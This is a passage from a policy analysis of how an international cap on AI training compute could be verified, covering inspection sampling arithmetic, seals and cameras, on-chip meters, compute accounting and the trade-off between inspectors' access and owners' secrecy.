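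Unlike traffic monitors, auditors can trace where data goes. A company could otherwise sell inference to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate and grade training data and then hand the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data and other records from serving them. It would prefer to have auditors check the shares, but thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties are harsh.

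The safety share raises a similar question, because much safety research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share for ordinary research would then pay for all of the computation, while its competitors would also benefit. The share would start at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it. In its modeling, the group assumes that even with the full 25%, safety work improves capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly.

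Required shares are a form of measured use, so they require the same access, and they do not cap the total compute used for research. For a company with 100,000 H100s, the 5% share is 5,000 H100s, which would do about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at half utilization. If the company doubles its hardware, it can double its research compute. The AI Futures Project would respond by measuring what the models can do and adjusting the shares.

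The two methods could work together. A company would put the hardware that serves customers in pods and accept a full count for everything else. Auditors would check only that the pods' output goes to customers, which is far less to examine than the company's entire research program.

### Converting existing data centers

The AI Futures Project expects that auditors would not be enough for a deal between the United States and China. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* relies instead on an inference-only retrofit, which converts existing data centers so that they can serve customers but not train models. If no retrofit is ready when governments want a deal, the group thinks each country might have to shut down most of its accelerators temporarily. Even pods with known gaps would be better than a shutdown for the owners and their customers.

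The retrofit is still mostly an idea. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists a demonstration as a next step, and Rodriguez and Cox's summary lists retrofit kits among the things engineers still have to build. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) requires any system between rival states to be quick to install in existing data centers. Lucid plans to build a prototype within months and sees its design as a first phase, to be followed by methods that record a cluster's traffic and repeat some of its computations.

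Owners may be willing to accept slow links because they also make a model harder to steal. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic as one of its security measures. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes much stricter, purpose-built facilities with one-way links and fixed software. RAND says that companies could build them today, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because they are so restrictive.

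The risk that the deal collapses is a harder problem. The AI Futures Project warns that a large stock of compute held back from AI development could then lead to very fast progress. A traffic limiter is a box at the edge of a rack, and an owner who no longer cares about inspectors could bypass it quickly. Removing the fast cables and switches between the racks would be better, because replacing them throughout a large data center takes time and is hard to hide. START I allowed large reductions in a missile's warhead count only if the owner destroyed the old platform. By the same logic, owners who only install limiters should get a small reduction in their compute count at most, and those who remove the fast cables and switches should get a larger one.

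## What a spot check can establish and how many are needed

An inspector can see whether an owner has really removed the fast cables between two racks, but only on the day of the visit. A spot check is a short-notice visit to a sample of sites or machines, to compare them with what the owner has declared. How many visits an agreement needs depends mostly on how large a violation it has to catch and how long the violation stays visible. (Calculations below without a named source use standard sampling formulas and invented examples.)

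### A visit from start to finish

No AI treaty has an inspection protocol yet. START I's rules supply some of the steps for one, and Avellar and Grunewald's procedure for checking exported chips supplies others.

The owner first files a declaration listing the accelerators at each site by type, serial number and rack position, along with the links between them. Avellar and Grunewald would add shipping and receiving records, and the names and credentials of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The declaration freezes when the inspectors announce a visit, so the owner cannot amend it to match what they will find. The inspectors pick the site at random and name it as late as possible. Scher and colleagues would require that inspectors be able to reach a declared cluster within 12 hours.

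Inspectors need to draw two samples at the site. First, they pick machines from the owner's list and ask to see them, which tests whether the declared machines exist. This sample can't include machines the owner left off the list, so the inspectors also pick positions on the floor and check that whatever stands there is listed.

Inspectors need to do more than match serial numbers. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the allegations, the men showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already gone to China, and one of them posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to verify credentials, examine labels for tampering and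 test that the equipment works. A stronger but slower test is to verify a running chip's identity using its built-in cryptographic key.

The inspectors then trace the cables, read the speeds of the network switches and try to send more data through a restricted link than the declaration allows. They photograph what they checked and list every discrepancy in a written report.

| Declared fact | What a visit can confirm | What it can miss |
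|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators | The racks hold as many as the list says | Accelerators at another site |
| Type and serial number | The sampled chips are genuine and working | False entries outside the sample |
| Cabling | The links match the declared layout | A cable that staff unplugged an hour earlier |
| Link limits | The limiter blocks excess traffic that day | A bypass before or after the visit |
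| Workload | Nothing | Any prohibited training run |

The last row is the most important, because training leaves no mark on the hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) concludes that inspections can reveal an unauthorized data center, but probably not an unauthorized training run unless the chips keep activity logs. This limitation matters only for clusters whose attributed count is above the cap.

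### How many machines to check

Suppose that an owner has misdeclared a fraction f of the machines. One machine picked at random is in order with probability 1 − f, and n machines are all in order with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability P of finding at least one bad machine is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

If 5% of the machines are misdeclared, inspectors have to check 59 machines for a 95% chance of finding at least one misdeclared machine (2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, rounded up).

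| Misdeclared machines | Sample for 90% detection | Sample for 95% | Sample for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A useful shortcut for 95% detection is to divide three by the fraction. The total number of machines does not appear in the formula, so 299 checks do about as much at a site with 100,000 machines as at one with 10,000. (At a small site, slightly fewer are enough, because inspectors do not check the same machine twice.)

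CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) applies the same formula to exports. If smugglers have taken 10,000 of a million controlled chips, 229 random inspections have a 90% chance of catching at least one missing chip. To reach that confidence within any six-month period, the government would need about 460 inspections a year. If the stock grew to ten million, the same 10,000 chips would be only 0.1% of it, and the government would need about 5,000 inspections a year. CNAS estimates that such a program would cost roughly $11 million to $12 million a year, with owners mailing in the selected chips and staff spending under ten minutes on each. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a deadline of 24 to 48 hours for sending a chip, which is too short to bring it back from another country unnoticed. Mailing works well for an inventory, but inspectors can't tell from a mailed chip how its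 owner had connected it.

Sampling is also a poor way to find a few critical changes. If ten altered chips among 10,000 are enough to join a set of pods into one cluster, a sample of 299 has about a 26% chance of including at least one. Inspectors should check every link that leaves a pod and use sampling for the machines inside, where a violation has to involve many items to be worthwhile.

### How many sites to visit

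Now suppose that a country declares 100 sites, five of the declarations are false, and inspectors visit ten sites. The chance that they miss all five is:

95/100 × 94/99 × … × 86/91 ≈ 58%

They therefore have a 42% chance of finding at least one false declaration. If only one declaration is false, the chance is 10%. To reach a 95% chance, they would need 45 visits in the first case and 95 in the second. These figures assume that a visit to a false site always exposes it. If a visit exposes a false site only 95% of the time, the 42% falls to about 40%. The choice of sites therefore matters far more than a few extra checks at each one.

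Choosing sites with equal probability makes sense only if they are similar in size. Suppose one site has 50,000 H100s and the other 99 share another 50,000. A false declaration at the large site could hide a far bigger training run than one anywhere else, but ten visits would have only a 10% chance of including it. If inspectors instead choose sites in proportion to their attributed counts, each draw has a 50% chance of picking the large site, and five draws have a 97% chance of picking it at least once.

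If five of the small sites have false declarations, weighting lowers the chance that ten draws find at least one of them from 42% to about 23%. Weights based on the owner's declaration also favor an owner who lies about size, since a site declared to have 500 accelerators that actually holds 50,000 would almost never be drawn. It would be safer to weight each site by the number of accelerators its power supply could support, and to draw some of the visits with an equal chance for every site.

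### How often to come back

A spot check can also catch a violation only if it is still under way when inspectors arrive. If inspectors visit a site at random times, averaging r visits a year, their chance of catching a violation that lasts d years is 1 − e^(−rd). A 90-day training run lasts 0.247 years, so with an average of four visits a year, they have a 1 − e^(−0.986), or 63%, chance of catching it.

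| Visits per site per year | 30-day violation | 90-day violation | One-year violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 12% | 39% |
| 1 | 8% | 22% | 63% |
| 4 | 28% | 63% | 98% |
| 12 | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The top row is close to the rate of inspections under New START. That rate worked better for missiles because an owner who secretly adds warheads wants to keep them there, while a training run may be over in a few months. Visiting each of 100 sites twelve times a year would take 1,200 visits, compared with START I's yearly quota of 28.

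The table also shows that an owner can easily lower the chance of detection by using more accelerators for less time. With four visits a year, tripling the number of accelerators to finish a 90-day run in 30 days cuts the chance from 63% to 28%. This is harder to do if only small clusters are permitted.

Fully random visits sometimes leave long gaps. Inspectors could instead come on one random day in each calendar month, which would catch every violation that lasts 90 days. But an owner who had a visit on the second of the month would know that nobody was coming again until the next month, so the schedule would need a few extra random visits.

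### Notice, seals and cameras

All these figures assume that the violation is still visible when inspectors arrive. An illegal cable between two clusters may not be, because staff can unplug it in minutes. Even an hour's notice then reduces the chance of detection to almost nothing, however many visits the agreement allows. Removing a thousand undeclared servers takes much longer, so 12 hours' notice would do little harm. Negotiators should set the notice period by how quickly an owner could undo the violation, and use means other than spot checks for violations that an owner could undo before inspectors could reach the site.

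A seal is one of those means, since it closes a rack door or cable socket so that nobody can open it without leaving a mark. If an owner breaks a seal in March for a three-week run, inspectors can still find the damage in June. Detection therefore no longer depends on how long the violation lasts, and the frequency of visits determines only how long discovery takes, about three months on average with four visits a year. By then the owner may have finished the model, so seals are better at deterring violations than preventing them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise note that tamper-evident seals help to detect violators but do not stop them.

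Ordinary maintenance complicates sealing. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. CNAS estimated a failure rate of around 5% for chips in heavy use. At those rates, staff at a cluster of 10,000 chips would open sealed equipment roughly one to ten times a week, and each time someone would have to document the repair and apply a new seal.

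Cameras can cover these openings. Scher and Thiergart would point them at the chips to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies one. They would probably have international inspectors install their own cameras, and would also monitor the doors through which equipment enters and leaves. Precedents include the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA's) cameras at nuclear sites and those UN inspectors installed at missile-engine test stands in Iraq.

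Avellar and Grunewald worry that an owner could show inspectors an AI-generated video instead of a live feed. For fixed cameras, they recommend building a cryptographic identity into each device and placing every camera in view of another. They also mention a nuclear safeguards system that combines cameras with laser scanners, so a cheater has to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

Scher and Thiergart would use continuous monitoring wherever routine visits are too rare to catch owners moving chips. They also suggest gathering chips into fewer facilities, which would make the visits more effective. If the country with 100 sites had only 20, ten visits would have a 50% chance of finding a single false declaration, instead of 10%.

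### Sampling chips for records of training

A visit cannot show what a chip has been doing, so the chip would have to keep a record. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes building software into each chip that would, at random moments, save a copy of the model weights in its memory and store a hash of the copy, which is a short digital fingerprint. The owner would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would sample chips, read the hashes and ask for the transcripts that explain them. They would then repeat selected stretches of training on a small cluster that both sides trust, and compare the results.

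Shavit adds a factor to the sampling formula because a chip may have taken part in a prohibited run without saving a copy during it. If chips save a copy every ten days on average, about 95% will have saved at least one after 30 days. The fraction f is then the share of all chips used in the run, multiplied by that 95%. The table gives Shavit's sample sizes for a 90% chance of detection within 30 days of the end of a run, assuming chips as fast as an H100.

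| Size of run (FLOP) | Samples per year, 100,000 chips | Samples per year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ (projected) | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit also estimates how many inspectors it would take to monitor training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would need to sample about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 active at the IAEA in 2021.

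These guarantees apply only to runs of at least twice the stated size. A copy saved before a run passes the limit can't show a violation, so Shavit counts only the evidence from the second half of the run. To catch a run as it reaches the cap, inspectors have to set the formula's threshold at half the cap. For ten million H100s and a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, they would need about 1,500 samples a year, which is enough work for two inspectors. Under the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, the same number of chips would require 1.5 million samples a year and 1,500 inspectors.

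This system is harder to evade than site visits. An owner who trains on more chips for a shorter time leaves evidence on more chips, and the evidence remains after the run ends. Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps either, since each chip then goes through more rounds of sampling. Shavit finds that stretching a run to 100 times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%.

The system depends on several things that did not exist in 2023. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Chips that do other work, such as climate modeling, would need exemptions until inspectors could tell such work from training. The hardest problem is that nobody had a proven way to stop an owner from inventing a false training transcript that leads to the same weights. Shavit suggests making owners commit to their data and settings before training starts, but this does not obviously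 work when a model generates its own training data.

### What has changed since 2023

Later researchers have put more effort into devices outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still includes on-chip records among six layers of verification, but describes severe security challenges, such as suppliers that the other side does not trust. It adds network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. Some of these could be fitted to existing hardware, but Baker and colleagues expect that owners could get around both the on-chip records and the external devices until engineers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also classes Shavit's approach as needing more research and development.

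*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap that captures all traffic between a data center and the outside world. Inspectors could later replay the recorded inputs on a separate cluster and check that the outputs match. The paper leaves the replay and the search for secret communication devices to other work. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a procedure that rejects a transcript unless the computer that produced it can prove that it ran known software and the finished model appears in the transcript.

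*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a much simpler sensor, a coil that measures the electric current flowing to the hardware. After being calibrated on a recording of permitted work, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated hidden training with declared inference, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. But if the operator secretly trains during the initial recording, the calibration can include training as normal work, and the monitor then raises no alarm. Someone therefore has to supervise the recording, which is a good use for a site visit.

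### When honest owners fail a check

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One event is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate each monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms a year. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 1,250 servers, so one monitor per server would raise more than a million a year. An alarm like this can help inspectors decide where to look, but it cannot count as evidence of a violation.

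Inventory checks produce false alarms too, mostly because declarations go out of date. If owners update their declarations every 90 days, the longest interval that Scher and colleagues allow, a replacement rate of 0.45% a year would make about 0.1% of the serial numbers wrong by the end of that period, even at honest sites. If inspectors then checked 299 machines and treated any mismatch as a failure, 26% of honest sites would fail. Inspectors can avoid most of these failures by checking more machines and allowing a few mismatches. Every row below still has a 95% chance of catching a 1% misdeclaration.

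| Machines checked | Mismatches forgiven | Honest sites that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 26% |
| 473 | 1 | 8% |
| 628 | 2 | 3% |

At CNAS's failure rate of 5%, however, 1.2% of the entries would be out of date after 90 days. Honest sites would then look worse than a cheater who misdeclared 1%, and no sample size could tell them apart. Owners should record each replacement on the day they make it.

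When violations are rare, even a modest false alarm rate can make most failed checks false alarms. If one site in 100 is cheating and inspectors use the middle row of the table, only about one failed check in nine comes from a real violation. A failed check should therefore lead to more checks before anyone makes an accusation.

### Challenge inspections

In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a particular site because another party suspects a violation there. Unlike random visits, these inspections use what governments already know. Scher and colleagues list them with whistleblowers and intelligence as ways to find undeclared chips. Suppose one of 100 sites has a violation, and a tip gives an 80% chance that it is among a particular ten. Visiting those ten would find the violation with 80% probability, compared with 10% for ten sites chosen at random.

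Governments might rarely use a power to demand inspections of sites they suspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused member cannot refuse, but no member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years. An accusation can reveal an intelligence source, invite a demand in return, and embarrass the accuser if the inspectors find nothing. A training cap would work better if it gave each side a yearly quota of visits to sites of its choice, with no reason required. A targeted visit would then look like any other, and finding nothing would not embarrass the side that requested it. Some visits should still be random, because if suspicion prompted every visit, owners could learn what causes suspicion and avoid it.

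### What should follow a mismatch

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors include the owner's explanation and any proposed corrections in their report, and that an investigation accompany verification whenever there is reason to suspect a violation. CNAS suggests investigating the chip's current and previous owners, checking the owner's facilities and, if necessary, temporarily blocking further purchases.

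Under a training cap, inspectors should first seal the equipment so that the evidence can't change, then check every machine in the affected rack or room. The owner would then have a few days to produce repair logs or shipping records. A wrong digit in a serial number needs only a correction. Nobody builds a fake server by accident, so finding a single one should be enough to open a full investigation.

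An attributed count allows some responses to take effect automatically while the investigation continues:

- A missing accelerator keeps its place in the count until the owner proves its destruction.
- An accelerator that inspectors cannot identify counts at the highest score in the table of types.
- An undeclared link makes the clusters at both ends count as one.
- A pod with a broken seal loses its reduced count.

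These adjustments remove the benefit of a false entry once inspectors find it, but they don't punish the attempt. If an owner lost only the gain when caught, cheating would always be worth a try. For cheating to lose money on average, the penalty has to be about 1.4 times the gain if the chance of detection is 42%, and nine times the gain if it is 10%. A government can fine a company that much, but nobody can collect a fine between rival states, where the main threat is that the other side will leave the agreement and resume training.

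An owner may also refuse to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation, and that inspectors can presume it hides a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. In 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites in North Korea after finding discrepancies in the country's nuclear declaration. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had detected the problem but could not make the country comply.

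## What inspectors learn and what limited access costs

Inspectors who confirm that a data center obeys a cap also learn other things, some of them more valuable than the hardware. A government that turns inspectors away may be hiding a violation, or it may be protecting unrelated secrets.

### What a data center has to protect

A model's weights are usually the most valuable thing in the building. Anyone who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it, and the copy is small. DeepSeek's V3, for example, takes up 671 GB in 8-bit numbers, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The training code is also valuable to a competitor because it contains methods the developer may have spent years finding. Customer data is whatever users send to the model, which can include medical records or, for a government customer, classified intelligence.

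Network layout and physical security are of more interest to a saboteur. An attacker can use the layout to work out how many accelerators can train together and which switch failures would do the most damage. Knowing the guard shifts, camera positions and backup power supplies helps an attacker plan how to reach that equipment.

Baker and colleagues point out that a declaration of what the chips are doing is far more sensitive than a declaration of which chips an owner has, because the former contains the model weights and methods.

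### From satellite images to on-chip meters

Satellite images reveal almost nothing that an owner could otherwise keep secret, because rivals can take them without permission. The images can show construction, cooling equipment and power lines, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors can use them to tell an AI data center from any other kind.

An inspector who visits a site to count accelerators and finds 10,000 H100s can calculate that their owner could repeat GPT-4's training in about 47 days at half utilization. The inspector also sees the floor plan and the guards. If inspectors check the links between accelerators, they learn the network layout too, including its bottlenecks.

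Meters record the hardware's power use and network traffic over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can recognize AI training from such readings with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to fool it. The readings also show when a training run starts and ends, so a rival could use them to estimate the size of a model months before its release.

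Network taps expose more, because the traffic they copy can include weights, code and customer data. Inspectors can read that traffic only if the owner leaves it unencrypted or hands over the key. A sealed device could analyze the copy and report only whether the traffic matches the declared work. But according to Baker and colleagues, nobody has worked out how to prove from such data that a cluster ran only the declared code. Tapping every link between chips would also require new hardware, because some links are proprietary or share a package with the chip.

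Shavit's system relies on recomputation, which requires the code, the data and saved versions of the weights. No owner would simply hand these over. Baker and colleagues describe how both sides could guard the cluster that repeats the work. The inspectors supply the chips and control the inner room, while the owner controls the outer room. The owner also blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and lets out little more than a pass or fail result.

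Recomputing inference also creates a problem with customers, because inspectors can repeat an answer only if the company has kept the prompt, and some AI companies let customers choose to have nothing kept. Baker and colleagues suggest storing prompts for only a few days or letting large customers keep their own records. The company would also have to record every random choice the model made, because otherwise a rerun might produce a different answer even if the company had reported the original honestly.

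An on-chip meter counts the operations an accelerator performs. It could report a single total, which would expose much less than recomputation does, but some designs have access to everything the chip handles.

| Access | What inspectors can establish | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A large data center exists | Location, cooling and power equipment | Available now |
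| Counting visit | Number and types of accelerators | Capacity, floor plan, guards | Under a year |
| Link check | Which accelerators form a cluster | Network layout and bottlenecks | Under a year |
| Power and traffic meters | Roughly how busy the hardware is | Timing and size of training runs | Available now for whole sites; chip-level meters need development |
| Network taps | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Weights, code and customer data in transit | Analysis unsolved; the strongest versions need new hardware |
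| Recomputation | Whether the declared work took place | Weights, code, training data and prompts | 1 to 5 years |
| On-chip meters | Operations performed | One total, or everything if someone breaks into the meter | 1.5 to 4 years to develop, then 4 to spread |

Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated the times for visits, link checks and recomputation, and those for on-chip meters come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. These are all development times, and negotiating access could easily take longer.

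### Compute accounting

Compute accounting combines several of these levels. The operator declares everything its accelerators did in a period and proves as much of it as possible. Inspectors subtract the proven work from what the hardware could have done, then check whether the remaining compute would have been enough for a forbidden training run.

The simplest version works in chip-hours. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100s runs for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and the operator proves 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of permitted work. That is what the cluster would do at 40% utilization if it did nothing else. The inspectors do not know that it ran at 40%, so they assume that a skilled operator could have reached 50%:

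3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP / 1.78 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour ≈ 17.3 million chip-hours

About 4.3 million chip-hours remain unexplained, enough for 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the same utilization. The attributed count for this cluster at its peak is 7.7 × 10²⁵, ten times as much. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the attributed count leaves the matter open, while compute accounting clears the operator for those 90 days. (The figures are an illustration, and the inspectors would also have to confirm that no declared run exceeds the cap.)

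Inspectors have to assume high utilization. If they assumed 40%, they would find no unexplained chip-hours, and an operator who secretly reached 50% could use the 4.3 million spare chip-hours for anything. However, a high assumption leaves an honest but inefficient operator with chip-hours it cannot explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors help such operators run their chips more efficiently.

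The remainder also accumulates and at this rate would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP after about four months, so clean quarterly results do not rule out a year-long run. A developer could also combine hidden work with a declared run that stays just under the cap. Baker and colleagues would allow for this with a safety margin, for example by testing each part against half the limit. The cluster in this example would fail that test.

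### The missing half

Inspectors could instead estimate the operations that the chips performed and compare them with the operations declared. The two can differ even when nobody is cheating. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Storing all the intermediate results that training will need again takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. The declaration leaves out these repeated operations.

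The extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be these repeats or a second, hidden run. If inspectors accept 50% more compute than the developer declared without question, a developer with enough memory to avoid the repeats can use the whole allowance for something else. The allowance is large enough to hide a run at the cap once the developer's declared training totals twice the cap. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, fewer than 200 H100s could do both the declared and the hidden training in a year at half utilization. Under a cap of 10²⁷, it would take almost 200,000.

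An allowance of 50% seems generous, because repeating the entire forward pass once, in which data runs through the model, adds only about a third to the operations in ordinary training. An agreement could set a lower ratio or forbid repeats, but Baker and colleagues warn that a ban would make training substantially less efficient. The comparison works better for inference, which usually involves no repeats.

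Total compute is hard to measure because a chip's utilization can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, and its electricity use depends on the type of calculation, the clock speed and the temperature. While training Llama 3, Meta found that its chips' speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Inspectors could instead compare the pattern of electricity use with the pattern expected from the declared work, as Kimpson's current sensor does, although an operator might learn to imitate the expected pattern.

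Operators could also exaggerate the permitted work. They might declare the same job twice, or submit code full of pointless operations that the chips never performed. Duplicates are fairly easy to find, but Baker and colleagues expect padded code to be harder to catch.

Compute accounting therefore gives a much tighter limit than an attributed count, but most of the improvement depends on recomputation and the access it requires. Scher and Thiergart warn that in some futures where countries need such agreements, a government might guard its AI code as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. Pods would make this access unnecessary wherever their restricted links rule out a large run.

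### The trade-off between transparency and security

The problem is much older than AI. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a country's weapons to prove compliance, but not so much that it threatens the country's security. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a limit.

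Some agreements need little access. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, mention the SALT I and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties, under which each side relied on its own intelligence gathering. This approach suits large, fixed equipment with one purpose much better than it suits biotechnology, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory may hold unrelated trade secrets.

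An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a national-security analysis outlet, draws on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) to make this comparison. The article places AI hardware between the two cases. A large cluster is as visible as a missile site, but it may serve customers, scientists and the military at the same time.

Past treaties fit this pattern. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues score the verification of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START I scores highest, at about 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scores about 19. They chose the weights themselves, so small differences mean little. They attribute the high scores largely to politics, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason to demand inspections of each other. They expect deep access to AI systems and training data to be much harder to implement and justify.

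War on the Rocks goes further than Coe and Vaynman, arguing that solving one of these problems can make another worse. Better analysis of monitoring data detects more violations but also reveals more secrets. The inspected country responds by restricting the data, which leaves inspectors less certain, and opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand more access. Countries must also consider what future AI systems could infer from records that inspectors collect today.

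The article applies this to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs in advance. Inspectors under such an agreement have to establish what the chips are doing, so they need more access than an attributed count requires.

### Three inspections or seven

The article's historical case is the failed attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. In August 1960 it suggested 20 inspections and the Soviet Union proposed three, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The next year the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send "NATO spies". It accepted inspections again in December 1962, but the two countries never agreed on a number. By February 1963 the United States was asking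 for seven a year, and the Soviet Union would agree to two or three.

War on the Rocks argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not findings from seismology. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that Kennedy's administration disagreed internally about how many inspections it needed. Simple arithmetic supports the argument. If one of 50 suspicious tremors in a year was a test, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but it is hard to see why seven inspections would be safe and three reckless.

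The two sides agreed later that year to ban tests everywhere except underground, which removed the need for inspectors. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 tests underground.

This history supports the point about politics better than the claim that assurance leads to demands for more. The United States reduced its demand from 20 inspections to seven while seismology was improving. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in March 1963 that advances in detection had made American insistence on inspections appear unwarranted. Better instruments seem to have reduced the demand for access, even if they did not settle the dispute.

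The argument is more plausible for AI, because a power meter inside a data center records the power drawn by everything the owner runs there, whereas a seismograph outside the Soviet Union recorded little except explosions and earthquakes.

### Do attributed counts escape the trade-off?

An attributed count avoids the most serious exposure, because inspectors have no reason to look at weights, code or customer data. They do need a list of sites, the hardware at each and the links between them. According to the United Nations brief on verification, the trade-off is most acute where basic facts such as location and computing capacity could reveal other strategic secrets, and a count consists almost entirely of such facts.

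Baker and colleagues are less worried about a list of sites. They acknowledge that an enemy could use it to choose military targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. This precedent is more reassuring about the locations of large data centers, which satellites can find anyway, than about their cabling. The links in a cluster are more like a command network than a base, and START I never required either side to reveal its command network.

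An attributed count does offer a way out, because an owner can accept a higher count instead of giving access. If the owner refuses to show the cables, everything at the site counts as one cluster. A military site could even keep inspectors outside, where they would measure its power supply and assume that it holds the most efficient accelerators on the market. By Nvidia's specifications, a server with eight B200s draws up to about 14.3 kW, so a 20-megawatt supply could run about 11,000 B200s, or 25,000 H100-equivalents. If the site actually held H100s, its capacity would be about 16,000, and secrecy would raise its count by roughly 60%. (This ignores cooling. A real rule would also need a margin, because chips can do more work per watt when they run below full power.)

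Assigning a fixed count works only when there is room for it under the cap. A large cluster has no room under the strictest cap, and letting inspectors examine its work instead would expose the information that the fixed count was meant to protect. Reducing the count for inference also exposes some of that information, because someone has to monitor the traffic.

Regular updates also leak information, because a rival that receives a new inventory every 90 days can see how fast a country is expanding and where. The country could limit this by publishing its total and handing over the list of sites in encrypted form, with a separate key for each site. Inspectors would pick entries at random and receive only the keys to those entries. Ten visits a year to a country with 100 sites would then reveal at most ten of them, although satellites would probably find the largest ones anyway.

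### The case for meters on the chip

In principle, on-chip meters offer the best trade-off between verification and secrecy of any method, since a chip could report how much it computed and nothing else. A War on the Rocks article calls this property filterability, meaning that inspectors receive evidence of compliance without the surrounding secrets, and the owner can check what they received. According to the article, it is conjecture whether monitoring of AI hardware can achieve this against a determined state.

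*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs. The cheapest uses the H100's existing counters for operations, memory accesses and power. Engineers built these counters for debugging, and they are accessible through the chip's firmware, so this design is the weakest of the three against an owner who wants to cheat.

Another design spreads small security circuits across the chip, each of which blocks part of the chip when an allowance runs out. Ten thousand of these would take up less than 1% of an H100. The third design uses an enclosed supervising processor like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues describe. An enclosure is easier to protect, but breaking into that one processor defeats the whole system, and nobody has published how much this design would slow the accelerator.

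The paper, published in April 2026, rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. It finds that the mechanisms most needed for treaties, including on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training and enforcement built into the hardware, are the least mature. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough. If serious work had begun when the paper appeared, the meters would become common sometime between late 2031 and 2034. The paper also warns that chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to put meters in every chip.

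Security may take longer than the engineering. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in the security features of Intel and AMD processors. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after sale, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Among experts consulted for the United Nations brief, the most optimistic estimate is that hardware verification between states could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it cannot be done.

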